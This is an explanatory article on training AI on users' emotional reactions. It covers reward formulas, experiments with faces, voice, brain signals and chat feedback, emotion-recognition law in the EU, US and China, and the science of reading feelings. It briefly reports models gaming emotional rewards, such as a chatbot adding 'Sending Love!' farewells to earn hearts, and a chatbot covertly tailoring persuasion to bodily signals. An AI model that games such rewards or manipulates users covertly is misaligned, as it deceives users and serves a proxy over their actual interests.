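# Legal limits on emotion recognition and the training of AI on users' feelings

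## What does it mean to train AI on people's feelings?

Affect-based training changes an AI system's behaviour using signals of how people feel about what it does. Psychologists use the word "affect" for emotions such as anger or joy, longer-lasting moods, and the basic sense that something is pleasant or unpleasant. The signal can be a smile, an irritated tone of voice, a curt message or a heart emoji. Researchers and companies have used such reactions to teach software which of its outputs were good. Some of these methods now fall under laws that restrict reading emotions from people's faces, voices and bodies.

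### From a frown to a changed model

*Empathetic Personal Virtual Digital Assistant*, a Microsoft patent application (Chandrasekaran, Ghotbi and colleagues, 2019), describes an unusually complete design for a voice assistant that learns from users' emotional reactions. The assistant listens to the user's tone and can also watch the user's face through a camera. A machine learning model estimates the user's emotional state from these inputs. The assistant then chooses its words, volume and tone to move the user into a different state, observes the reaction, and trains on it. The application is not evidence that Microsoft built the assistant. Hume AI, however, advertises a similar idea as a product. Its *Emotional intelligence for any application* offers developers a voice interface that "learns from users' reactions to self-improve by optimizing for happiness and satisfaction".

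Suppose a user asks such an assistant about tomorrow's appointments. After a cheerful preamble, it reads out all nine. The user frowns and says "yes, fine" in a flat voice.

A camera records a few dozen images a second, and software turns each one into numbers for the angle of the head and the strength of particular muscle movements around the brows and mouth. Other software measures the loudness, pitch and pace of the voice. An emotion estimator, trained on many labelled examples, uses these measurements to guess what the person is feeling, for example that they are probably annoyed.

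The next step turns the guess into a score for the reply. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) studies conversations meant to complete a task, such as booking a table, with simulated users. Its scoring rule is simple: +1 if the user's next emotion is positive, 0 if it is neutral, and −1 if it is negative. The method then compares each reply's score with the scores of alternative replies to the same request, so that a reply is rewarded for leaving the user happier than the alternatives would have, rather than for the user already being in a good mood.

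Finally, a training program adjusts the assistant's internal parameters to make it slightly less likely to give the long answer and slightly more likely to give a short one. After enough adjustments, the assistant behaves differently. Its designers can choose whether this change applies only to the person who frowned. Chandrasekaran and colleagues allow for learning about one user, a group of similar users, or the entire population.

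### The vocabulary of training

The score is called the *reward*, the number that training tries to increase. The assistant's rule for choosing what to do is its *policy*. Formally, as Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, set it out, a policy assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation, and the aim is to find the policy with the highest expected value of

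r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where each r is the reward at one step and γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, fixes how much later rewards count. With γ at 0, only the very next expression on the user's face matters. With γ close to 1, an answer that irritates the user now and saves trouble later can still come out ahead, provided that somebody measures the later relief. *Reinforcement learning* is the family of methods that improve a policy by trying actions and observing the rewards.

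People cannot judge every practice answer that a large model produces, so developers train a second model, the *reward model*, on people's judgements to predict how they would rate an output. Its predictions supply the reward for training the main model. This method is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. Bergmann's explainer for IBM, *What is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)?*, gives the example of jokes, which people can easily rate even though it is hopeless to define "funny" in mathematical terms.

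In the usual form of RLHF, a company pays raters to compare answers under written guidelines. Affect-based training typically relies on users instead, many of whom do not know that they are judging anything. *Implicit feedback* is a reaction that reveals a person's judgement even though the person did not give it as a rating. It is attractive because it requires no extra effort from users, who already react to machines, for example by scowling.

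How a person feels after an answer can differ from how they feel about the answer. Someone who learns from an assistant that their flight is cancelled will look unhappy however good the answer was, and a careless scoring rule would penalize the assistant for the cancellation. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) try to preserve this distinction by defining dissatisfaction as an affective reaction to a response that seems to have missed what the user wanted. But a frown alone doesn't show whether the user is reacting to the response or to the news.

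### Five kinds of signal

The signals differ in how much they reveal, but their legal treatment depends mostly on whether they are *biometric*. The EU AI Act defines biometric data, roughly, as personal data obtained by technical processing of a person's physical or behavioural characteristics. The classifications in the table below follow the European Commission's February 2025 *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, except for the last row, which is inferred from the definition.

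| Signal | Examples | Usually biometric under the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Face and posture | smile, frown, nod, slumped shoulders | Yes |
| Voice | pitch, loudness, pace | Yes |
| Body and brain measurements | heartbeat, brain activity, eye movements, typing rhythm | Yes |
| Wording of messages | a complaint, thanks, a request to try again | No |
| Deliberate ratings and emoji | stars, thumbs up or down, hearts | No |

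Inferring a person's mood from what they type is sentiment analysis, which the Commission places outside biometric data, but the rhythm and pressure of their typing are biometric. The same distinction presumably applies between the sound of a voice and a transcript of the words. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's general law on personal data, has a narrower definition, which requires that the data allow or confirm the unique identification of a person, so the same recording can be biometric under one European law and not under the other.

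**Face and posture.** Cui and colleagues asked 17 people to watch a simulated taxi drive around a grid. The taxi earned 6 points for picking up a passenger and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car. The viewers' pay depended on its earnings, but nobody told them to teach it anything. The researchers then trained a neural network to infer from the viewers' faces and head movements which kind of event had just occurred. It did better than chance. In a live trial with new viewers, the taxi earned more than a randomly driven taxi in nine of the ten cases, though random driving is a low bar. Six of the researchers tried the same task by watching the recordings, and only one beat chance by a statistically convincing margin. The researchers point out that a smile can mean satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration.

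The network in this experiment mapped facial movements directly to reward, without labelling an emotion. This matters legally because the Commission's guidelines distinguish between observing that someone is smiling, which is not emotion recognition, and concluding that the person is happy, which is. It is not obvious whether a system that simply learns to assign value to smiles is doing emotion recognition.

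The commercial argument for training AI on voice is that tone carries information a transcript loses. Hume AI's *Emotional Intelligence Is a Training-Time Property, Not a Prompt* argues that a reward for emotional skill has to come from the audio itself, because a system trained only to transcribe speech learns to ignore hesitation and strain. The argument is plausible, but the paper offers no measurements to support it, and Hume AI sells such rewards.

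**Body and brain measurements.** *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (Santaniello, Brower and colleagues, 2026) used brain recordings from 21 people who had watched or steered a simulated robot as it picked up and placed an object. The recordings came from functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which uses light to track changes in blood flow in the brain. A decoder sorted the signals into "good move" and "bad move" with moderate success, scoring about 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The robot learned better when the decoder's output adjusted the algorithm's estimates of each action's value, but adding the output to the reward made almost no difference.

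This can only loosely be called training on feelings. The decoder's labels recorded whether the robot's move was close to optimal, and the researchers assumed that viewers would have agreed. The data include no actual opinions from the viewers, let alone emotions. The same doubt applies to much work with bodily signals, because an intimate measurement does not necessarily measure feelings.

**The wording of messages.** The evidence of feeling in a message is usually mundane. In one exchange from Saito and colleagues, a user asks ChatGPT for an Instagram biography for a shop that sells Apple Watches, receives a florid one about "Timekeepers of Innovation", and replies "SHORTER". The researchers had 824 user messages from 107 conversations, along with the users' own reports of which answers had dissatisfied them. About 17.8% of the messages followed such an answer, and blind guessing would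 score the same on the researchers' measure. Their best detectors scored about 33%, which is better than guessing but far from reliable. Some methods did much better when they could compare a message with the user's previous one, which suggests that displeasure shows partly as a change of manner.

Detecting users' dissatisfaction does not guarantee that a model can learn from it. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) used feedback from two large collections of chat logs to test whether a model improves when training uses what users objected to, as well as the fact that they objected. This helped on short questions written by people for testing, but not on longer and more complex ones.

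**Deliberate ratings and emoji** are the least intrusive signals and, so far, have the best evidence from a large product. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied the heart that users of Meta's chatbot can attach to a reply. About one reply in a thousand received one. The team trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a reply would get a heart, then trained the chatbot on that prediction together with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version that weighted hearts most heavily received 28% more of them than the baseline. Users often left a heart when ending a conversation warmly, and when hearts were weighted too heavily, the model began adding farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!".

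Han and colleagues call the hearts implicit signals, but they are closer to ratings because a user has to press and hold a message to leave one. Still, a heart is like the smile and the sigh in that it expresses a feeling, in this case warmth, which is not quite the same as a judgement that an answer was correct.

### Detecting, responding, training

Three activities go by names like "emotional AI", and arguments about the law go wrong when people run them together.

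Building an emotion detector means teaching a model to label feelings correctly. This can involve reinforcement learning, which makes it easy to confuse with training a model to please people. *Facial-R1* (2025) gives a face-analysis model a reward of 1 when the emotion it names matches the human annotation and 0 when it does not, alongside rewards for identifying the right muscle movements and for presenting its reasoning in the right format. None of these rewards depends on pleasing anyone, so the model scores just as well for correctly labelling a face as disgusted as it does for correctly labelling one as delighted.

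Responding in the moment means using a detector's output to shape the next reply. *Nuance Automotive Demonstrates Driver Emotion Detection at CES* describes an in-car assistant from Nuance, a maker of speech software, that was chatty when the driver smiled and terse when he frowned. Such products were common at China's 2026 World AI Conference, where Yicai's *当AI开始捕捉人类情绪，多模态情感识别步入物理世界* (2026) found tutoring software that adjusts its teaching script and pace to the learner's state. The driver's frown changes the assistant's reply but need not change the model, and if nobody stores the frown, no record of it remains.

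An AI system can be trained to respond well to users' feelings. *Sympatheia* (2026) is a voice assistant that adapts to estimates of the user's feelings from speech, face, bodily signals or text. It was trained on examples that pair one request with several replies for different emotional states. This training teaches the assistant how to respond to a user's mood, but does not score it by how the user feels afterwards.

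Training another model on the detector's output is affect-based training in the strict sense. A person's frown then helps shape how the model behaves, even after the recording is gone. The training can also affect people whom nobody ever observed. For example, a developer could film a few hundred volunteers, turn their expressions into a reward model, and use it to train a text-only assistant. All the emotion recognition would happen before release, and the released assistant would contain no camera or detector.

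Real designs mix the three. In the opening claim of the Microsoft application, "the machine learning model" determines the user's emotional state, and the system then trains that same model on the user's response. Taken literally, this training improves the detector. In later claims, the phrase covers a model that learns which features of a reply bring about a particular reaction, then generates replies to bring it about. A lawyer and an engineer could read the application and reach different conclusions about what the product does.

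### The laws in outline

Several bodies of law affect how AI can be trained on people's feelings, though few of their provisions mention training. Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI that infers emotions from biometric data in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains, emotion recognition counts as high-risk and is allowed under strict requirements. The GDPR also applies. It covers all personal data, including chat messages, and limits the reuse of data for new purposes. The United States relies on state privacy, biometrics and employment laws and on general federal consumer protection law. One of the newest state laws, GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), forbids California employers to use AI surveillance tools to infer employees' emotional states, whether or not the data is biometric.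 China regulates human-like AI services directly. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) reports that interim measures from five government agencies came into force on 15 July 2026. The law firm Latham & Watkins describes separate Chinese rules from March 2026 that require expert ethics review for certain high-risk AI work affecting people's behaviour, emotions or health.

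## How does a system learn from emotional reactions?

Ordinary software can record and measure a frown. Researchers disagree mainly about what role an expression should play in the system's learning, and the hardest practical problem is identifying which of the system's actions the person was reacting to.

### The calculation, step by step

Pollak, Salfinger and Hummel (2022), in *Teaching Drones on the Fly*, used an especially simple way of turning an expression into a reward. Standard software looks at a video frame and estimates the probability that the face shows each of seven emotions. The reward is a weighted sum of those probabilities:

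r = 3·p(happy) + p(surprised) − 2·p(disgusted) − 2·p(afraid) − 3·p(angry) − 3·p(sad)

Here r is the reward and each p is the probability of one emotion, averaged over about ten frames from five seconds of video. The seventh category, a neutral face, has zero weight.

If the software rates the user's face as 50% neutral, 30% angry, 10% sad and 10% happy after the assistant reads out all nine of tomorrow's appointments, the reward is 0.3 − 0.9 − 0.3 = −0.9. The researchers chose the weights themselves, and other choices would be just as defensible. It isn't obvious that surprise should count as mildly good, or that sadness should count as exactly as bad as anger.

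The frown also arrives late. By the time it appears, the assistant may be on the third appointment, and a system that blamed whatever it was doing at that instant would learn the wrong lesson. TAMER, a framework that Knox and Stone introduced in 2009 for training software with button presses, spreads each reaction over the actions that might have caused it:

hᵢ = cᵢ₁r₁ + cᵢ₂r₂ + …

In this formula, hᵢ is the reward credited to action i, r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the first and second reactions, and cᵢ₁ is the probability that the first reaction was a response to action i. The designer works out these probabilities from how long people usually take to react. Suppose that 20% of reactions come within one second, 60% after one to two seconds and 20% after two to three. If the assistant's decision to read the full list came one to two seconds before the frown, that decision gets 0.6 × −0.9 =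 −0.54. The preamble before it and the appointment after it get −0.18 each.

The system then revises its estimate of how good the action is:

new Q = old Q + α(h + γV − old Q)

Q is the estimated total reward from the action, and h is the reward just credited to it. V is the estimated value of the resulting situation, and γ is the discount factor described earlier. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Suppose Q starts at 0 and α is 0.5. If nothing of value follows, V is 0 and the new Q is −0.27. A policy that always picks the action with the highest estimate will now choose a short summary, whose estimate is still 0. But suppose the full list spares the user a missed meeting, so that V is 0.8, with γ at 0.9. The term in brackets becomes −0.54 + 0.72 = 0.18, the new Q is +0.09, and the assistant keeps reading out full lists despite the same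 frown.

Each command to their drone was a separate trial, so Pollak and colleagues left out the γV term and averaged the rewards for each action. That is reasonable for a drone fetching a hammer, but less so for an assistant whose answers may benefit the user later.

### Experiments with faces

A system can use a person's facial expressions to predict the reward instead of treating them as the reward itself. Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton (2016) did this in *Face valuing*. A simulated artificial hand had to choose a grip to fit an object, and the user pressed a button that lowered its reward by 5 whenever it chose badly. The learning program received only the positions of 23 points around the user's eyebrows and mouth as input. It learned which expressions tended to come before a button press, so it could change the grip before the user pressed.

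In the hardest test, each of 15 rounds brought a new object. The user pressed the button 137 times on average with the program that used facial expressions, against 624 times with a program that had data on the object and the grip but not the face. The comparison favours the face-based program because the other identified each object only by an arbitrary label, so nothing it learned about one object could help with the next. When there were only two grips to choose from, the program without face data did better. All the data came from a single well-practised user, whom the researchers had asked to make clear and repeatable expressions. The face-based program learned to cycle through the grips until the user looked pleased, which works only while somebody is watching.

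Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018), in *Learning via social awareness*, chose drawing, a task with no correct answer. Webcams recorded 28 people as they looked at 334 sketches by a drawing model, and software measured how much amusement, contentment, sadness and concentration their faces showed compared with each person's usual expression. In a pilot with seven people, contentment had correlated with higher ratings of the sketches (0.58) and concentration, which looks much like frowning, with lower ones. One network then learned to predict viewers' expressions from the drawing model's internal code for a sketch. A second network learned to alter the codes so that the predicted expressions improved.

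The researchers tested the result on 79 new people, who did not know which model had drawn each sketch. They preferred the retrained model's sketches 2,843 times and the original's 1,770 times. This is better evidence than most in this field, because the researchers asked people which sketches they liked instead of counting smiles. The method worked even though facial expressions were a poor signal. People smiled at the idea of an AI drawing or at their own faces on the screen, and one smiled broadly at a scribble. Their faces also grew sadder as they saw more sketches, whatever the sketches were like.

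The largest experiment took place at the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam, where 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 used TAMER to train a character in a version of *Super Mario*. They pressed one key for good behaviour and another for bad. The researchers told some visitors that their facial expressions would also train the character, but only the key presses did. They showed some visitors a leaderboard that ranked them against the family and friends training alongside them. Afterwards, the researchers used the videos of 498 visitors to train a network to predict whether each key press was positive or negative from the two seconds around it.

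The network was right between 62% and 79% of the time, depending on the group. It did best with visitors who were competing and believed that their expressions counted, and worst with those who were only pressing keys. The researchers then replayed the recorded training sessions with the network's predictions in place of the key presses. In three of the four groups, the character learned little more than it would have from random feedback. In the fourth, it scored about 10 points, compared with about 20 for perfect predictions.

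These results are discouraging for anyone who hopes to learn from involuntary reactions. Faces were most informative when people were performing for the camera. The network also had an advantage that a real product would lack, because the key press marked the moments to analyze and the network did not have to detect whether an expression was related to the game.

Cui and colleagues trained a network to estimate what an event was worth from viewers' reactions, without key presses, hand-picked weights or emotion labels. The viewers' pay depended on a simulated taxi's earnings, so the researchers could treat a reaction to a crash as an example of how a face shows a loss. The network received measurements of the viewer's face and head from before to after each event, because people wince in anticipation as well as afterward. It then calculated the probabilities that the event was worth +6, −1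 or −5 points, without producing a label such as "angry" or "pleased" at any step.

In the live trial, the program started with no information about which objects on the map were good. Three values can be assigned to three kinds of object in six ways, and the program began by giving each assignment the same probability. After each event, it raised the probability of the assignments that fitted the viewer's reaction and lowered the others, then drove as if the most likely one were true. In seven of ten sessions, it ended up giving the highest probability to an assignment that leads to the best possible driving.

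The researchers also labelled smiles, pouts, eye-rolls and other gestures in the videos by hand, and marked each as positive, negative or neutral. The best version of the network learned to predict these labels as a side task, so the claim that the method names no emotion needs a qualification. This matters if a developer wants to argue that a similar system infers no emotions. A version without the side task still beat chance, but the statistical evidence for this was weaker.

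Because the network never received the taxi's position or actions, the researchers could try it on a different task, in which a robot sorted rubbish for recycling. They pooled the reactions of 14 people to rank eight recordings of the robot from best to worst. The ranking agreed fairly well with the true one, scoring 0.70 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. All the viewers were in an isolated room with nothing else to look at, and they had money at stake. Learning from the reactions of someone half-listening to an assistant while cooking would be much harder.

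The drone experiment is the closest of these to a user teaching a product. Sixteen volunteers taught a simulated drone which of three commands meant "find the hammer", "find the book" and "find the bottle", using only their facial expressions as feedback. The drone learned all three commands correctly in 57% of the 21 completed sessions and two in another 19%. Guessing each command independently would get all three right about 4% of the time. Although the volunteers knew that their expressions were the teaching signal, the system assigned a positive reward to a considerable number of reactions they meant as negative. Some volunteers' positive and negative expressions were easy to tell apart, while one volunteer's barely differed.

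Learning from emotional reactions may be even harder in conversation. *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (2025) describes a system meant to detect, from people's faces, when a robot talking with them had caused a misunderstanding. The system performed worse than expected, so the researchers asked whether people show displeasure to a robot as they would to another person.

### Language models and written reactions

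A chatbot can collect users' reactions without a camera because users type them. Liu and colleagues labelled 109 conversations by hand and found that more than half of users' messages in the later stages of a chat contained feedback on the previous answer. Most of this feedback was negative, and praise was rare. Users rephrased their requests, complained, corrected the chatbot or demanded missing detail.

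Such feedback is plentiful but hard to use. When the researchers asked a language model to sort messages into praise, complaint or neither, it was right only 55% of the time on the fully labelled conversations. Praise was also a poor guide to good behaviour, because users tended to praise a model for going along with requests it should have refused. In one of the two collections, many of the requests that led to praise were attempts to get round the model's safety rules.

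The researchers then trained models on the logs. The obvious method was to encourage the kinds of answers that users praised and discourage those they complained about. This left one model, Vicuna-7B, with roughly the same score on a benchmark of short questions, but lowered its score on a harder benchmark from 26.0 to between 21.3 and 24.3, depending on the collection. A second model improved in most of the tests. In the other method, a stronger model rewrote the answers that had drawn complaints, and the weaker model learned from the rewritten versions. This often produced large gains, but the complaints contributed little to them. On the harder benchmark, training on rewritten answers to randomly chosen messages worked at least as well as using rewritten answers to messages where the user had complained.

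One remedy is to discard most reactions. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) trains a small language model on users' written reactions, but scores only those that give a clear verdict on the result. Sarcasm, hedging, silence and "thanking the effort rather than the result" do not count. A clear verdict scores 100 for exactly right, 80 for acceptable, 20 for an answer that missed one part of the request and 0 for wrong. The rule about thanks is sensible because a user can feel warmly towards an assistant that has just failed, and a system rewarded for that warmth would learn to be likeable instead of correct. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) argues that a reward model trained on uncorrected implicit feedback misjudges what users prefer, and proposes a statistical correction that improved the models trained with it.

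Once a reply has a reward, the update works differently from the assistant's table of estimates. A language model can produce far too many replies to keep a separate Q for each, so training adjusts the model's parameters directly. In its simplest form, the rule is:

new θ = old θ + α·A·∇log π(y|x)

Here θ is the model's parameters, α is again the learning rate, and π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives reply y in conversation x. The symbol ∇log π(y|x) is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that reply more likely. A, the *advantage*, is the reply's reward minus a benchmark, such as the average reward of alternative replies. A positive advantage makes the reply more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. A toy model might have only two possible replies, with one adjustable score for each and a 50% chance of giving either. If α is 1 and the long reply has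 an advantage of −0.5, a single update cuts that reply's probability to about 38%.

Training requires many thousands of reactions, and developers can simulate users instead of waiting for real ones to respond. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a project at the Chinese technology company Tencent, used a language model to play people in need of support. Each simulated user had a personality, a background, a goal and a hidden intention. After every reply, the simulator wrote out the character's thoughts and updated an emotion score between 0 and 100. The conversation stopped when the character's emotional goal was met, when the score hit zero or after ten turns. The reward was the final score divided by 100.

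The training used 500 scenarios on topics such as academic stress and conflicts with other people, and the model had to write out its reasoning before each reply. Its score on a benchmark of emotional support rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 of the best commercial model in the comparison. The share of conversations that ended with a score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. Without the written reasoning, the same training method reached only 61.7, and models trained that way tended to fall back on safe phrases such as "I'm here for you".

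The same language model played the users in training and in the benchmark, so the score shows that the trained model became very good at pleasing that simulator. It is less clear what else the score measures. The gain was smaller in everyday small talk, from 37.8 to 62.1, although the simulator scored those conversations too. The researchers call the emotion scores "verifiable" because each follows from reasoning that the simulator writes down. This is a weaker sense than in mathematics, where a program can check whether an answer is correct. The researchers cite evidence that the simulator's scores track established psychological measures of empathy, but no real person's feelings entered the training. The same is true of the training in *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*.

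### Voice and brain signals

Research on voice systems often uses the user's emotion but not their reaction to the reply. *EchoChat* (2026), a spoken dialogue system, has a reward model that takes in the user's recorded speech, the emotional state inferred from it and the system's spoken reply. It scores the reply from 0 to 5 for how supportive and appropriate the content is, and 1 or 0 for whether the tone of voice suits the user's state. Some of its training data is synthetic speech in deliberately unsuitable tones. The reward therefore depends on how the user felt before the reply, and nobody records whether they felt better afterwards.

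*Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists many systems that aim to make generated speech, text or images emotionally fitting. Their feedback comes from sources such as reward models, language models acting as judges, and reference examples. One of the speech systems is designed to resist *reward hacking*, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing what its designers wanted.

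Brain signals are closer to a real reaction. When a person notices a mistake, electrodes on the scalp can pick up a characteristic response called an error-related potential. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) describes this response as appealing because it is automatic and involuntary, so a robot could learn from it without interrupting anyone. Because the response is involuntary, the person also cannot easily withhold it.

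The benefits so far are modest. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) added the estimated error signal, multiplied by a weight, to a simulated robot arm's ordinary task reward. The arm succeeded in 22% of attempts without the brain signal, 37% with a weight of 0.3, and 14% with a weight of 0.5. The spread around each figure was larger than the differences between them, so the best weight is uncertain. Santaniello and colleagues, who worked with blood flow in the brain, corrupted the decoder's output with more and more random errors, and the robot's improvement shrank accordingly. This suggests that the brain signal had produced the improvement. The signal helped only when they introduced it early in training.

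Other recent systems adapt to bodily signals without training the main model. In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) recorded brain activity from ten people as they judged AI-generated images. A classifier distinguished satisfaction from dissatisfaction about 81% of the time, after the researchers removed trials in which people changed their minds. When the classifier detects dissatisfaction, the system rewrites the image request and tries again, but the image generator's parameters stay the same. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) studies a chatbot that adapts its persuasion to bodily signals within a conversation, without the user's knowledge. A developer who kept either system's recordings could later use them to train a reward model, which is technically easy, but neither system requires it.

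### What companies say they do

Hume AI makes the most explicit claims about learning from the voice. In April 2024, the trade publication Biometric Update quoted the company's founder, Alan Cowen, as complaining that current AI relies on "superficial human ratings". Cowen said Hume was building "AI that learns directly from proxies of human happiness" and would "update that knowledge with every new person it talks to". In an interview with Every, a media company, he reasoned that people prefer whatever will make them happier, more amused or more awestruck, so their emotional reactions are the key to learning what they want. On its website, the company presents this as an ethical principle, that "algorithms should be guided by our emotions", and attributes the underlying idea to the philosopher David Hume.

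Read literally, the statements describe a commercial product that uses affect-based training on users' voices, but they don't specify the mechanism. A system that "learns from users' reactions" might update its parameters after each conversation, or it might adjust its replies during a call and discard those adjustments afterwards. Hume might also collect measurements from many calls and use them to train the next version. Each of these involves different data, kept for a different length of time.

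Hume's customers also receive data that they could use to train models themselves. A 2025 Hume AI product page offers them full transcripts along with "expression measurements, call recordings, and satisfaction metrics". The page presents these as analytics for tracking how well a voice agent performs, but together they record what the agent said, how the caller sounded and whether the caller was satisfied. That is nearly everything needed to train a reward model. As of January 2026, Hume also sold expression measurement as a separate product, according to Contrary Research, an investment firm's publication.

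The first-hand evidence is thinner for the big voice assistants. Besides Microsoft's patent application and Nuance's car demonstration, there is a proposal from Jaques and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google Brain. They asked readers to imagine a home assistant that would treat an angry or frustrated tone as a penalty and learn not to repeat whatever had caused it. None of these documents shows that a mass-market assistant learns from its users' tone of voice.

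The best-documented case of a large product learning from emotional reactions is still the heart button in Meta's chatbot, which involves no inference from a face or a voice.

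## Can emotions be read from faces, voices and bodies?

Faces, voices and bodies carry some information about how people feel, but rarely enough to tell what a particular person is feeling at a particular moment. Psychologists have disagreed for decades about how strong the connection is and why it varies so much. The EU's legislators cited doubts about the science when they restricted emotion recognition. These doubts matter less for training, because a signal that is useless for judging one user can still help to improve an assistant.

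### Three views of emotion

The American psychologist Paul Ekman is the best-known defender of the *basic-emotion view*, which holds that a few emotions, usually happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise, each have a characteristic facial expression that people everywhere share. In Papua New Guinea, Ekman asked members of a preliterate group to show how they would look if, for example, their child had died. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* recounts that Americans recognized these expressions with high accuracy, and that the New Guineans reliably recognized Americans' posed expressions. Defenders of the view accept that people can suppress a feeling or follow local rules about what to show, but they usually treat such variation as separate from the emotion itself and expect to find a recognizable core pattern underneath.

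Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist at Northeastern University, defends a *constructionist view*, in which "anger" names many different episodes that people group together because the grouping is useful. An angry person may shout, cry, freeze or smile, depending on the situation, and the body prepares differently for each. The theory therefore predicts variation, with no core pattern for a detector to find.

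Dacher Keltner, a psychologist at Berkeley, and Alan Cowen, the founder of Hume AI, think that expressions are more varied than Ekman's six categories and partly shared across cultures. In an article published alongside a critical review that Barrett co-wrote, Cowen, Keltner and two colleagues argued that people express more than 20 emotions through the face, voice and body, in ways that vary with culture and situation. They proposed mapping these expressions with machine learning and very large datasets. Cowen's company sells emotion measurement, so he has a commercial stake in the answer.

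Researchers in the opposing camps agree more than their public exchanges suggest. Keltner co-wrote in 2017 that there is "no one-to-one correspondence" between facial movements and experiences of emotion. Almost no one in the field believes a smile always means happiness. Researchers disagree about how much expressions vary and whether the variation is noise.

### What a smile is worth

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, the critical review by Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), starts by distinguishing the probability that a happy person smiles from the probability that a smiling person is happy. Marketing for emotion recognition tends to blur the two. An emotion detector needs the second probability because it works backwards from the expression to the feeling, which is called a *reverse inference*.

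Suppose that 20% of an assistant's users are pleased with an answer. Of the pleased users, 30% smile, and of the others, 10% smile for some unrelated reason. Then

p(pleased | smile) = (0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.06 / 0.14 ≈ 0.43

Pleased users are three times as likely to smile, but more than half of the smiles come from users who are not pleased, because those users are far more numerous. A smile still raises the probability that a user is pleased from 20% to 43%, and the absence of one lowers it to about 16%. These probabilities depend heavily on how many users were pleased to begin with. If half of them were, 75% of smiles would come from pleased users, so a detector that does well in a laboratory where everyone watches comedy clips may do badly in a banking app.

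Barrett and colleagues set four conditions for inferring an emotion from an expression. *Reliability* means that people who feel the emotion usually make the expression (the 30% in the example), and *specificity* means that other people rarely do (the 10%). *Generalizability* requires the pattern to hold across studies and populations. *Validity* requires independent evidence that the person really is in the emotional state. For reliability and specificity, the researchers count rates of 70% to 90% as strong evidence, 40% to 69% as moderate and 20% to 39% as weak, using thresholds adapted from earlier work.

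### How often faces match feelings

In a typical experiment, researchers show people something meant to provoke an emotion, ask them what they feel, and record which facial muscles move. Barrett and colleagues report a meta-analysis that combined the results of 76 such studies, with 4,487 participants. On average, the expected expression appeared in 22% of emotional episodes, ranging from 11% to 35% depending on the emotion. The correlation between the strength of the expression and the measure of emotion averaged 0.31, where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect one. Both results are weak by the review's thresholds.

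The evidence on specificity is worse, because most studies do not report how often people make an expression without feeling the emotion, so nobody can do the smile calculation with real data. Some individual findings are discouraging. Only 8 of 55 winning judo fighters in one study, and 25 of 119 in another, produced a *Duchenne smile*, which raises the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes and is often taken as the sign of genuine happiness. Whether a fighter was interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than how happy they said they were.

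In an updated analysis, *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) concluded that the six classic emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted expressions. The average effect size for emotion and expression occurring together was 0.13 when the researchers required the full expression, and 0.23 when they also accepted part of it. The correlation between the intensity of the feeling and that of the expression was 0.30. The link between emotion and expression was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise.

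A reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), draws the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. It points out that the association is about 50% stronger than a typical finding in social psychology, and stronger than roughly three-quarters of the effects reported in earlier meta-analyses of social and personality psychology. The reply also objects to some exclusions, such as Durán and Fernández-Dols's decision to leave studies of amusement out of their main analysis of happiness. Including those studies would have strengthened the result.

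The two sides are answering different questions. A correlation of 0.30 is large for a field where most effects are small, and it is good evidence that feelings influence faces. But it means that expressions account for only about 9% (0.30 squared) of the variation in what people report feeling, which is far too little to justify telling an individual that they are angry. Whether it is enough for training AI depends on what accounts for the other 91%.

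### Posed faces and real ones

Despite this weak link, people seem to read faces easily, partly because many experiments use posed photographs. Healthy adults correctly label about 80% of one standard set, according to *Representations of facial expressions since Darwin*. Barrett notes in an essay for general readers that Westerners pick the expected word about 85% of the time when given a list of emotion words. Barrett and colleagues found that agreement is low when people have to come up with the word themselves.

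*Emotions Are Perceived Differently From Posed and Spontaneous Facial Expressions* compared the two kinds of expression in three studies with 470, 438 and 1,500 participants. People recognized emotions much better from posed faces. They recognized negative emotions better than positive ones on posed faces, but positive emotions better on spontaneous faces. This is a problem for training an assistant on users' frowns. Written feedback has the opposite bias, since Liu and colleagues found that most of what users type about a chatbot's answers is negative.

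Even professional actors don't stick to the standard expressions when they are given a detailed situation. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* analyzed photographs of actors responding to written scenarios that covered 13 emotions. Only fear, happiness and surprise had even moderately reliable and specific expressions. A detector trained on stock photographs of angry people has therefore learned a convention for depicting anger, which real users may not follow.

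### Expressions around the world

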